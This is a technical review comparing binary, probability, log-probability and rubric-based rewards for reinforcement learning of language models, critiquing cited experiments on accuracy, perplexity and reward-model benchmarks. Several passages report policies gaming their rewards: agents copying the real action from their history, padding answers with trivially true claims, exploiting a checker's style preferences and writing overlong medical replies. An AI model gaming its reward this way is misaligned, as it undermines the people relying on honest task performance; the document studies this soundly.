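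Zhou and colleagues also found that a probability reward and a verifier's binary reward lead to similar accuracy. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes without a KL penalty. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering subjects from law to physics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% before training, 47.0% after training with a language model as verifier and 46.9% after training with VeriFree, which uses the probability reward.

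The two rewards agree on average only if a single string counts as correct. If the reference answer is 8/5, a good verifier would also accept 1.6, but VeriFree gives it no credit. The near-tie suggests that this restriction did little harm on MMLU-Pro, at least for this model.

Scoring a known answer after the policy's reasoning also raises a tokenization problem. A tokenizer may join the answer's first character to the character before it, so the token boundary can differ between the policy's answer and the known one. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the policy's response one character before the end of the tag that introduces the answer, where the tokenizer always starts a new token. Kwiatkowski and colleagues adopted the same solution.

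### The supervised term in the gradient

Changing the reward from probability to log-probability changes more than the credit given to reasoning. It also changes the strength of the supervised term, the part of the gradient that trains the policy directly on the answer. With z for the reasoning, a for the sampled answer, a* for the known answer and p for its probability after the reasoning, the three updates, before subtracting any baseline, are:

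exact match: 1[a = a*] · ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a | x, z) )

probability: p · ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a* | x, z) )

log-probability: log p · ∇ log π(z | x) + 1 · ∇ log π(a* | x, z)

With exact-match and probability rewards, the policy learns the answer mostly after reasoning that leads to it, whereas a log-probability reward gives the answer term a weight of 1 after any reasoning, good or bad.

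Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The log-probability update still makes "6" more likely after that reasoning. They suspect this teaches the policy to ignore its own reasoning, and offer it as one possible reason the methods in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* did worse than training with a verifier. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

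The case of a single-token answer shows how strong the effect is. The model converts a raw score for that token into its probability, p. Raising the score slightly increases log p at a rate of 1 − p, and p at a rate of p(1 − p).

| | Flawed reasoning, p = 0.02 | Sound reasoning, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards the answer, log-probability | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Push towards the answer, probability | 0.02 | 0.09 |

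With a log-probability reward, training pushes the answer hardest after the worst reasoning, about fifty times harder than with a probability reward. After sound reasoning, the two rewards push almost equally hard.

The experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore change both how training credits the reasoning and how strongly it trains the answer. Either change could explain the large improvement in perplexity.

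*GeneralThinker* removes the supervised term by treating the log-likelihood as a fixed number during the update. Its experiments compare this reward with a binary one, using GRPO to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same 21,204 questions. Average accuracy on seven maths and science tests was 31.48% with the binary reward and 31.49% with the log-likelihood reward. The log-likelihood reward scored higher on all four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, averaging 36.4% against 34.6%. So a log-likelihood reward can train reasoning without direct supervision on the answer.

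It is less certain that the log-likelihood reward is better than a binary reward on general questions. *GeneralThinker* does not report repeated runs, but another of its experiments gives an idea of how noisy the results are. The paper's full method adjusts the credit within each response, favouring reasoning tokens that become more likely when the prompt reveals the answer. A setting, λ, controls the strength of this adjustment, and λ = 0 gives the plain log-likelihood reward.

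| λ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General average, % | 36.4 | 34.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 34.0 |

The scores fall, rise and fall again as λ changes, which would be unlikely if λ had a smooth effect. The swings of about 2 points look like variation between runs, and they are as large as log-likelihood's 1.8-point lead over binary. The four tests also overlap, since MMLU-Redux consists of re-checked questions from MMLU, so winning on all four is weaker evidence than winning on four independent tests.

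### Long answers

Exact match is useless for proofs, because a policy will practically never reproduce a reference proof word for word. Using the probability of the whole answer as the reward has the same problem, because that probability is tiny. Before training, Llama's perplexity on the proofs was 3.62, which gives a 200-token proof a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so good and bad reasoning get the same reward. RLOO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a step that might enlarge the differences.

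| | Before training | Probability | Average probability | Log-probability | Supervised, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

These are perplexities, so lower is better. The probability reward did not improve the policies on proofs, and on Alpaca it made Llama worse and Qwen slightly better. The log-probability reward and JEPO both matched supervised training to within 0.01 in every row.

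Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results suggest that average probability performs well everywhere, though they conclude that only log-probability does. Average probability came within 0.03 of log-probability in every row of this table, because one improbable token in a long answer cannot cancel the reward for the others. On the maths problems with groups of 32, it had higher greedy accuracy than log-probability in three of four settings and higher sampled accuracy in all four. The main reason to prefer log-probability is its perplexity on short answers, the measure it directly optimises.

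The long-answer results also depend entirely on perplexity, and nobody graded the proofs or replies that the trained policies wrote. A valid proof that uses a different method from the reference would score badly, and a policy could learn to predict the style of the references without proving anything new.

### The collapse of reasoning length

Policies trained with log-probability rewards matched supervised training on long answers by learning to answer with almost no reasoning. Llama's average reasoning on proofs fell from 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's from 226 to 5. On Alpaca, Llama's fell from 134 to 14 and Qwen's from 84 to 17. These counts include a few formatting tokens, which account for 5 tokens even in supervised training without reasoning.

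Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause in the starting model. They generated 1,000 chains of reasoning for each of 100 problems from a data set and measured how the length of the reasoning correlated with the log-probability of the known answer. For the proofs, the correlation was slightly positive when they pooled all the problems, but clearly negative within individual problems. RLOO compares responses to the same prompt, so it reinforced the shorter ones.

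On MATH, the correlation within problems was also negative for the log-probability reward, and the reasoning shortened at first. Its length then recovered, presumably because the policy had learned to reason in ways that helped. With the probability reward, the correlation within problems was slightly positive, and the reasoning did not shorten early in training.

The logarithm does not fully explain the shorter reasoning, because rewarding average probability also cut it to between 9 and 15 tokens on all the long-answer data. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer preserved the length on proofs, but only because the policy learned nothing there. On Alpaca, that reward shortened Qwen's reasoning to 17 tokens.

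Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies:

- A stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning longer, but the policy then predicted the known answers less well.
- A penalty for every token below a minimum length, with minimums from 100 to 500 tokens, had the same drawback.
- A "warm start" first trained the model to write the known answer after samples of its own reasoning. Later reinforcement learning then left 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning instead of about 5, but the perplexity stayed close to that of supervised training.

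The third result suggests that part of the problem was that the model was not used to having reasoning between the question and the proof. Before training, it predicted a proof better directly after the question than after its own reasoning. The warm start got it used to having reasoning in between, but the reasoning still brought no measurable benefit.

One possible reason for the collapse is that a long answer gives the model room to work things out as it writes, so separate reasoning adds little. Another is that the training was too short. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, JEPO eventually overtook supervised training on long answers, but those runs lasted about ten times as long and used larger batches and a lower learning rate. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not repeat their experiments at that scale, so longer training may overcome the collapse.

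### A judge with access to the answer

Long answers are easier to score if a language model compares the response with the reference. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. The reference answers to their maths questions averaged about 34 to 54 words. A second set of questions covered college subjects such as medicine, law and economics.

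The judge reads the last step of the response and the reference answer, then outputs a verdict. The binary reward is 1 if the verdict is positive, and the "soft" reward is the probability of a positive verdict (p in earlier sections). Both rewards come from the same judge, so this experiment tests the form of the reward more directly than most. Su and colleagues used three related training algorithms and two judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts.

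| Algorithm and judge | Maths, binary | Maths, soft | College subjects, binary | College subjects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE, 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO, 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO, 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

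The form of the reward hardly affects results on maths. Su and colleagues suggest that the judge is nearly certain about maths answers, and a soft reward p close to 0 or 1 is almost binary. On college subjects, where matching an answer to the reference is harder, soft rewards score 1.9 to 3.9 points higher than binary ones with REINFORCE and RLOO.

With REINFORCE++, that advantage disappears, and the binary reward leads by 1.5 points with the larger judge. Changing only the algorithm raises the binary result for that judge from 26.6% to 30.3%, as much as changing the reward does. The table supports soft rewards for answers that are hard to match, but only under some algorithms. The paper reports no repeated runs from which to estimate the noise.

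Su and colleagues' scaling experiments used only binary rewards, so they don't test the claim in the paper's introduction that soft, model-based rewards "consistently scale better" than rule-based binary ones. The experiments compared binary verdicts from a 7B judge with a rule that checks whether the reference answer appears in the response. As the training data increased from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, accuracy with the judge rose from 63.4% to 65.0% on maths and from 30.8% to 35.0% on college subjects. With the rule, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 51.7% on maths and from 26.2% to 16.9% on college subjects. This is evidence that the judge is a better verifier than the rule.

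Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the final tests, so policies might have scored higher by learning to produce answers that particular model accepts. Su and colleagues checked its grades against GPT-4o's and found strong agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.86 for maths and 0.88 for the other subjects. That makes a large distortion less likely, though two language models can make the same mistakes.

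### Partial credit for wrong answers

A continuous reward can do much worse than a binary one if it measures the wrong thing. Su and colleagues also tested a soft reward that used no judge. It divides the number of words that the response and the reference share by the number of distinct words across the two.

Suppose the reward is word overlap with a reference answer, and the reference for Tim's problem is "He saves $34". The wrong answer "He saves $42" shares two of four distinct words with the reference and gets a reward of 0.5, but the correct answer "The answer is $34" shares one of six and gets 0.17.

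With REINFORCE, the binary rule produced a policy with 57.2% accuracy on maths, compared with 41.7% for word overlap. The starting model scored 43.4%, so training with word overlap made the policy slightly worse. The binary rule also did better with the other two algorithms and on the college subjects. Su and colleagues suggest that extra words in correct responses lowered their word-overlap scores.

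*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) tested a more elaborate mixture. Its continuous reward combined closeness to the correct number, the model's perplexity on its own text, signs of careful reasoning (length, words that mark steps, and mathematical symbols), and consistency between reasoning and answer.

The closeness part includes the term exp(−ε), where ε is the relative error. The $42 answer to Tim's problem is off by 8/34, so it gets 0.79 out of 1 on this term. Other terms reward the right order of magnitude, and $42 also does well on those. This is a strange way to give credit on a word problem, because a serious mistake in reasoning can produce a close answer, while a sound argument with a slip in the last step can produce one that is far off.

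Sahoo trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school maths with four reward schemes:

| Reward | Accuracy | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, with a format bonus | 40% | 0.862 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.911 |
| Continuous first, then binary | 33% | 0.755 |
| Binary first, then continuous | 33% | 0.904 |

The results don't fully support the abstract's claim that the two hybrids converge faster and train more stably than either pure scheme. The hybrids and the continuous reward all reached their best accuracy at step 4, only one step before binary. Both hybrids have lower stability scores than the continuous reward, and one scores well below binary. The stability score is 1/(1 + variance of the reward), so a constant reward would get a perfect score even though a policy can learn nothing from it.

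The ranking by accuracy is also uncertain. Sahoo used one random seed, 200 training steps and 100 test problems. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the 12-point gap between binary and continuous rewards is about −1 to +25 points. The continuous scheme also adds several new criteria, so the experiment tests those criteria at least as much as the form of the reward. Sahoo observed that the model quickly improved on easy components such as perplexity but struggled to get more answers right.

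### The unbounded penalty of log-likelihood

Log-likelihood has no lower limit, so one very improbable answer can outweigh many good ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Beyond Prediction* with agents that act on images, such as a player that must cross a hazardous grid in the game FrozenLake. After each move, the agent compares its descriptions of the situation before and after, and infers which action caused the change. The known answer is the action it took. A reward for inferring this action is added to the reward for completing the task.

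Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the extra reward:

- **Match:** 1 if the inferred action is the real one, otherwise 0.
- **Log-likelihood:** log p − log(1/n), where p is the probability of the real action and n the number of possible actions. A random guess earns 0.
- **Margin:** the model gives every action a score from −5 to 5, and the reward is the real action's score minus the highest score among the others, divided by 10.

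With four actions, the log-likelihood reward cannot exceed log 4, or about 1.39. If the model gives the action taken a probability of 0.001, the reward is −5.5, so one such error cancels four near-perfect inferences. In another example, the agent moved right, but the model scored "left" 5, "right" −5 and the other two actions −1 and −5. The log-likelihood reward is then −8.6, while the margin reward is −1, its minimum.

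The scores in this set-up limit the penalty. The log-likelihood reward is lowest, at −9.7, when the real action gets −5 and all the others get 5. Unrestricted log-probabilities have no such lower limit.

The asymmetry makes it hard to choose a weight for the extra reward. A weight small enough to limit the penalties makes the positive rewards almost negligible. On FrozenLake, the success rate during training reached about 30% with the match reward and 53% with log-likelihood, though it fluctuated strongly with log-likelihood. Agents trained with the margin reward learned fastest and reached the highest success rate. In the main evaluation, they succeeded in 75% of cases, against 43% for a similar method without the extra reward.

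Leaked answers may explain some of the gap between match and margin. Liu and colleagues say that agents exploited the match reward by copying the real action from their interaction history. When agents could see that history with the margin reward, success on FrozenLake fell from 75% to 40%. If the match runs had the same leak, their poor result reflects the leak more than it reflects binary rewards. The paper also doesn't describe a version of log-likelihood with a floor much closer to zero than −9.7, such as −1.39 to match the upper limit. That version would have shown whether the size of the penalties was the problem.

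The training algorithm also determines how much damage an extreme penalty can do. Liu and colleagues used PPO, which does not normalise rewards within groups of responses to one prompt. GRPO does, so a single outlier in a group of eight can never have a weight below −2.65, but it squeezes the other responses together. Here are the weights for four lines of reasoning, one of which fails badly:

| Log-probability of the answer | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −9 |
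|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with log-probability as reward | +0.63 | +0.58 | +0.52 | −1.73 |
| Weight with probability as reward | +1.00 | +0.52 | +0.13 | −1.65 |

With log-probability rewards, the policy learns to avoid the failure but hardly distinguishes between the other three answers (probabilities 0.90, 0.74 and 0.61). RLOO lacks this normalisation, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues capped the overall size of each update, which also limits the damage from a single extreme reward.

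## Experiments with reward models that have no known answer to check against

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer. Reward models for these requests depend on people's judgements, either as training labels or as written criteria. Changing the form of the reward often means collecting different labels or using a different judge, so few experiments isolate the effect of the form.

### Ratings and preferences from the same annotators

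A reward model can learn to predict the rating a person would give a single response, or it can learn a Bradley-Terry score from preferences between pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found no public data set that allowed a fair comparison of the two approaches, so for *HelpSteer2-Preference* they collected both kinds of label for the same responses. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared two responses to the same prompt and marked the one they preferred as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear overall preference, which left 7,118.

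The preferences captured finer distinctions than the ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

All the reward models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. RewardBench tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
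| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, strength as a multiplier | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then Bradley-Terry with the multiplier | 93.7% |

The margin is the one Meta used for Llama 2. The multiplier instead goes outside the logarithm:

−m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so clear preferences have more influence on training. With the multiplier, the Bradley-Terry model comes within 0.3 points of the model trained on ratings. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from ignoring the strength of preferences, not from comparing responses in pairs. Using both ratings and preferences gives the best result.

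RewardBench only compares responses to the same prompt. It can't show whether a rating provides a more useful zero point than a Bradley-Terry score, or which reward trains a better policy.

After one further adjustment, the combined model reached 94.1% and led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. A year later, Wang and colleagues reported in their RLBFF paper that it scored 70.7% on a newer test, RM-Bench, and 43.1% on the hard part, below the 50% expected from guessing. A small lead on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that one form of label is better than another. In RLBFF, NVIDIA replaced ratings and preferences with Yes-or-No labels for individual principles.

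### Yes or No on a stated principle

The RLBFF data started from 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and written feedback from up to three people on each response. DeepSeek V3 extracted principles such as "clarity" from the feedback, along with a verdict and the passage that supported it. Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if every other annotator had raised something similar. This reduced the number of principles from about 1.2 million to 100,000, or 33,000 if matching principles from three annotators are counted once. Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted principle and verdict in 88.9% of cases.

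Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer Yes or No when given a prompt, a response and a principle. They compared its log-odds with the scores of a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. They also trained a Yes-or-No model on a single principle, helpfulness.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
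| Yes or No, trained only on helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Yes or No, trained on many principles, tested only on accuracy of information | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Yes or No, trained on many principles, tested with a principle for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The top two rows come closest to testing the form of the output. The Yes-or-No model leads by 1.4 and 2.5 points, but its labels also differ because they come from helpfulness ratings on which all three annotators fell on the same side. Adding many principles gives larger gains of 3.7 and 4.9 points. On JudgeBench, this gain disappears if the same model uses a single principle for all questions.

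Wang and colleagues say they used the principle that best described each category, but they used "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions, which is a little odd. If they tried several principles on the benchmark and kept the one that scored best, the scores in the last row would be too high. They do not say whether they did this.

The advantage also shrinks with a smaller base model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the principle-based model leads Bradley-Terry by only 1.1 points on each benchmark.

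About 65% of the labels were Yes, which could make the model lenient. Wang and colleagues balanced the labels for each principle by discarding slightly more than half the data. RM-Bench accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.5%, and JudgeBench accuracy stayed the same. The smaller data set may explain the fall. The experiment gives no sign that the imbalance did harm, which makes sense if the imbalance mostly adds a constant to the log-odds.

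Their strongest judge on RM-Bench (86.2%) and JudgeBench (81.4%) started from Qwen3-32B and learned to reason before giving its verdict. On a third test, which covers qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition, it scored 83.8%, below both the judge without reasoning (91.6%) and the Bradley-Terry model (89.5%). Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness.

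### Training a policy with the principle-based judge

Wang and colleagues used the reasoning judge to train a policy that also started from Qwen3-32B. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt without seeing the principle. The judge assessed each response against the principle attached to that prompt, and GRPO used the log-odds of Yes as the reward. They trained a second policy with the Bradley-Terry model.

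| Policy | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.0 | 67.6 | 9.38 |
| Trained with Bradley-Terry scores | 47.5 | 67.4 | 9.45 |
| Trained with log-odds from the principle-based judge | 55.6 | 70.3 | 9.50 |

The Arena Hard scores have 95% intervals of about ±1.5 points, so the 8.1-point difference between the trained policies is unlikely to be due to chance in the evaluation. But these intervals do not include variation between training runs.

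The RLBFF recipe as a whole worked better, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the log-odds reward. The two judges learned from different labels, and only the reasoning judge received a principle and reasoned before scoring. Their base models also appear to differ, since the reasoning judge started from the same model as the policy and the Bradley-Terry model apparently started from Llama-3.3-70B. A direct test would train two policies with the reasoning judge, one using its log-odds as the reward and the other using its probability or verdict.

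Wang and colleagues did not use Arena Hard's correction for length and formatting because its results depended on which other models' judgements were stored on the computer. Some of the gain could therefore come from changes in length or formatting.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues trained a different policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with the judge that answers immediately, without reasoning. Its Arena Hard score rose from 5.7 to 11.9 and its WildBench score from 52.5 to 59.2. Its final scores were lower than those of the policy trained with the reasoning judge. They attribute this to the judge's lack of reasoning, but the policy also started much lower, and it gained more on WildBench (6.7 points, against 2.8). They did no Bradley-Terry run for comparison, so the experiment shows that log-odds can train a policy without a reasoning judge, but not that they work better than another form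 of reward.

The software returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so Wang and colleagues assigned a reward of −50 when Yes or No was missing from that list and the log-odds couldn't be computed. They say this improves the judge's calibration by discouraging very low probabilities for either word, though they don't report measuring calibration.

As written, the rule can also give an excellent response a very low reward. If the judge gives Yes such a high probability that No falls out of the top 20, the reward is −50 instead of a large positive number. Suppose this happens to one response in a group of four and the others receive log-odds of 6, 7 and 8. GRPO's weights are then −1.73 for that response and +0.54, +0.58 and +0.62 for the others. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the rule applied during policy training.

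### A binary reward for factual accuracy

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a binary reward to reduce false statements. The researchers took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and searched the web for each one, using an existing response as the query. They stored up to ten pages per prompt and discarded prompts with fewer than three.

During training, a keyword-based search selects eight passages from the stored pages for each new response. Qwen3-32B reads the prompt, the response and the passages, and gives a reward of 0 if it finds a contradiction between the response and the passages, and 1 otherwise. Leaving out information is not an error, so "I don't know" also earns 1.

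A response with a false claim still earns a reward of 1 if none of the retrieved passages contradicts it. This rule is weaker than the one in the paper's abstract, which requires a response to be entirely correct.

The main continuous alternative, VeriScore, breaks a response into individual claims, retrieves evidence for each, and uses the share of supported claims as the reward. Chen and colleagues also used Qwen3-32B for this, and trained Qwen3 policies of two sizes with GRPO.

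| | Untrained | VeriScore | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 billion parameters** | | | |
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of other skills | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| **4 billion parameters** | | | |
| False claims in long answers | 66.2% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
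| Wrong short answers | 68.7% | 62.2% | 41.9% |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Average of ten tests of other skills | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.2 |

AlpacaEval is one of the ten tests in each average. With VeriScore, the larger policy's scores fall mainly on open-ended requests and hardly change on maths and coding.

The policy removed false claims selectively rather than cutting information at random. In biographies, the 8-billion-parameter policy went from 30.0 claims per response to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time. It was right on 40.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 22.3% before training. When the prompt required an answer to every question, its accuracy was the same as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

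Chen and colleagues attribute VeriScore's side effects to partial credit. Suppose six of a response's ten claims are correct. Adding ten trivially true claims raises its VeriScore from 0.6 to 0.8 without fixing any errors, while the binary reward stays at 0. Their examples show policies trained with VeriScore writing vaguer, more general text. They also argue that a continuous score passes on more of the noise from retrieval and checking than a binary reward does.

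A weakness of the binary reward is that it favors shorter responses. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, a response with 30 claims earns the reward 21% of the time and one with five claims 77% of the time, although the average share of correct claims is 95% in both cases. Chen and colleagues saw this problem when a policy trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001 wrote very short, uninformative answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 stopped this. The main 8-billion-parameter run used 0.001, so the value needed presumably depends on the model.

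The main comparison changes more than the form of the reward. VeriScore gives no credit for a claim without supporting evidence, whereas the binary reward penalises only contradictions. The two rewards also use different amounts of retrieved evidence. The VeriScore runs stopped at 1,000 steps instead of about 2,000, because longer training damaged other skills. On short questions, much of the difference may come from rewarding "I don't know", which a continuous score could also do.

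Three further experiments bring the comparison closer to the form itself:

- Converting VeriScore to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 0.5 still harmed performance on open-ended requests. A binary form alone is therefore not enough, though this threshold accepts a response in which half the claims are unsupported.
- Rewarding the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict led the policy to make correct but less relevant statements.
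- Asking the same checker for a rating from 0 to 10 led the policy to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles.

The rating experiment is the closest match because it keeps the checker model and the evidence the same. The scale measures the checker's confidence that the response contains no error, so it resembles a stated verdict probability more than a count of errors. Chen and colleagues plot the outcomes without giving exact figures. The experiment supports a binary verdict over a stated confidence, but it did not test the probability of the checker's verdict token.

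### Adding up the criteria in a checklist

Developers often judge an open-ended response against a checklist, called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to get a single reward from a rubric. In explicit aggregation, a judge answers Yes or No for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall score.

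If two responses are graded on the same rubric, the verdicts also determine which one scores higher. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers can therefore derive a preference from the verdicts but cannot derive the verdicts from a preference.

The judge's confidence about each criterion can enter the sum as log-odds, a probability or a verdict. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three using the same judge, criteria and responses. The table shows how often each form correctly ranked a whole group of responses by the number of criteria they truly met.

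| Judge and data set | Log-odds | Probability | Binary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 74.6% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 85.1% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 36.1% | 17.2% |

Ties explain much of the binary form's low accuracy, because a single tie between responses of different quality makes the whole order wrong. Finding only the best response is easier, and a tie earns partial credit. On this easier task, the gap on PointRubric is small with the Qwen judge, where binary verdicts reach 95.0%, log-odds 96.2% and probabilities 96.6%. The gap remains large with the Mistral judge, where binary verdicts reach 68.1%, log-odds 87.1% and probabilities 89.9%.

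Log-odds and probabilities differ little in ranking accuracy, but they produced different policies. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using the Qwen judge and GRPO. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

| Reward for each criterion | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 43.3 |
| Log-odds | 45.8 ± 0.4 |
| Probability | 48.5 ± 0.4 |
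| Clipped log-odds | 52.2 ± 0.3 |

This is the cleanest comparison of log-odds and probability rewards in an experiment without reference answers. The probability reward scores 2.7 points higher than log-odds, a gap several times the variation between seeds. None of the training runs used binary verdicts, so it is unknown whether their poor ranking accuracy would lead to a worse policy.

The unbounded range of log-odds probably explains part of the gap. Suppose one response receives log-odds of 4, 4 and −3 on three criteria, and another receives −3, −3 and 15. The first meets two criteria and the second only one, but the log-odds sum to 5 and 9, so one very confident verdict puts the second response ahead. Adding the probabilities instead gives 2.01 and 1.09, which puts the first ahead.

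Fan and colleagues' clipping method keeps log-odds but limits the extremes. It pools all the scores in a group, divides them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then replaces any score outside the range between the medians with the nearer median. In the example, the medians are −3 and 4, so the 15 becomes 4 and the totals become 5 and −2. Clipping also preserves differences that probabilities nearly erase, such as the one between log-odds of 6 and 10, if the group's range includes both.

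Another possible explanation is that a judge separates good from bad responses more sharply on some criteria, so those criteria count more in the sum. Fan and colleagues tested this by using the true labels to rescale each criterion so that all had the same average gap between good and bad responses. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, log-odds accuracy fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling also magnifies the errors on criteria where the judge barely separates good from bad.

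These results do not contradict RLBFF's use of log-odds. RLBFF judged each training prompt on one principle, so an extreme verdict could not outweigh other criteria. A response with an extreme verdict could still dominate the other responses in its group.

### When easy criteria outweigh the important one

When a reward sums the scores on several criteria, success on one can compensate for failure on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the consequences in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and measured coverage, the share of detailed criteria the responses met, and appropriateness, which was based on separate criteria that physicians wrote. A language model, not clinicians, judged both.

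Training with the weighted share of criteria met as the reward raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, which fits the definition of over-optimisation. The policy's answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid burying a referral in a long text.

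The researchers then grouped the criteria, counting a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Suppose a policy meets three criteria independently, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Raising the lowest probability from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance of meeting all three by 0.081, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it by only 0.009. In an equally weighted sum, both improvements would add the same amount.

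Their own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Scoring | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Original criteria, weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
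| ProRubric, all-or-nothing groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, four levels of credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Whether a group of criteria received all-or-nothing or graded credit made almost no difference. Judging related criteria together mattered much more, even when the judge gave a single overall score. Putting all the criteria into one group gave the same appropriateness but lower coverage, probably because all the responses then received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses.

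Limiting response length did not solve the problem, as a limit that shortened responses by 42% left appropriateness at 27.1. A stronger KL penalty preserved appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy close to where it started. None of the scoring rules in the table prevented appropriateness from falling far below the untrained policy's level either. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material continues to increase the reward.

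The comparison holds the criteria fixed, but grouping also changes the judge's input. The judge is given several criteria at once and returns one verdict for them, instead of judging each separately. Some of the improvement could come from judging the criteria together rather than from how the reward is calculated.

The pattern also varies by subject. On science questions, grouping the original criteria or scoring them together recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. On writing tasks, training on the ordinary sum of the criteria raised appropriateness by 16 points, so summing doesn't always cause harm.

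Other designs keep graded scores but limit how much high scores on some criteria can make up for low scores on others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes a weighted sum and then sets it to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents dependencies between criteria as a graph and reduces the credit for a criterion when the response has failed another that it depends on. Its method accepts either binary verdicts or probabilities.

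### What each experiment held fixed

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, reward models | Responses, annotators, base model | Ratings or preferences | Training loss |
| Wang and colleagues, reward models | Prompts, responses, base model | Bradley-Terry score or log-odds | Labels and, in the main comparison, principles |
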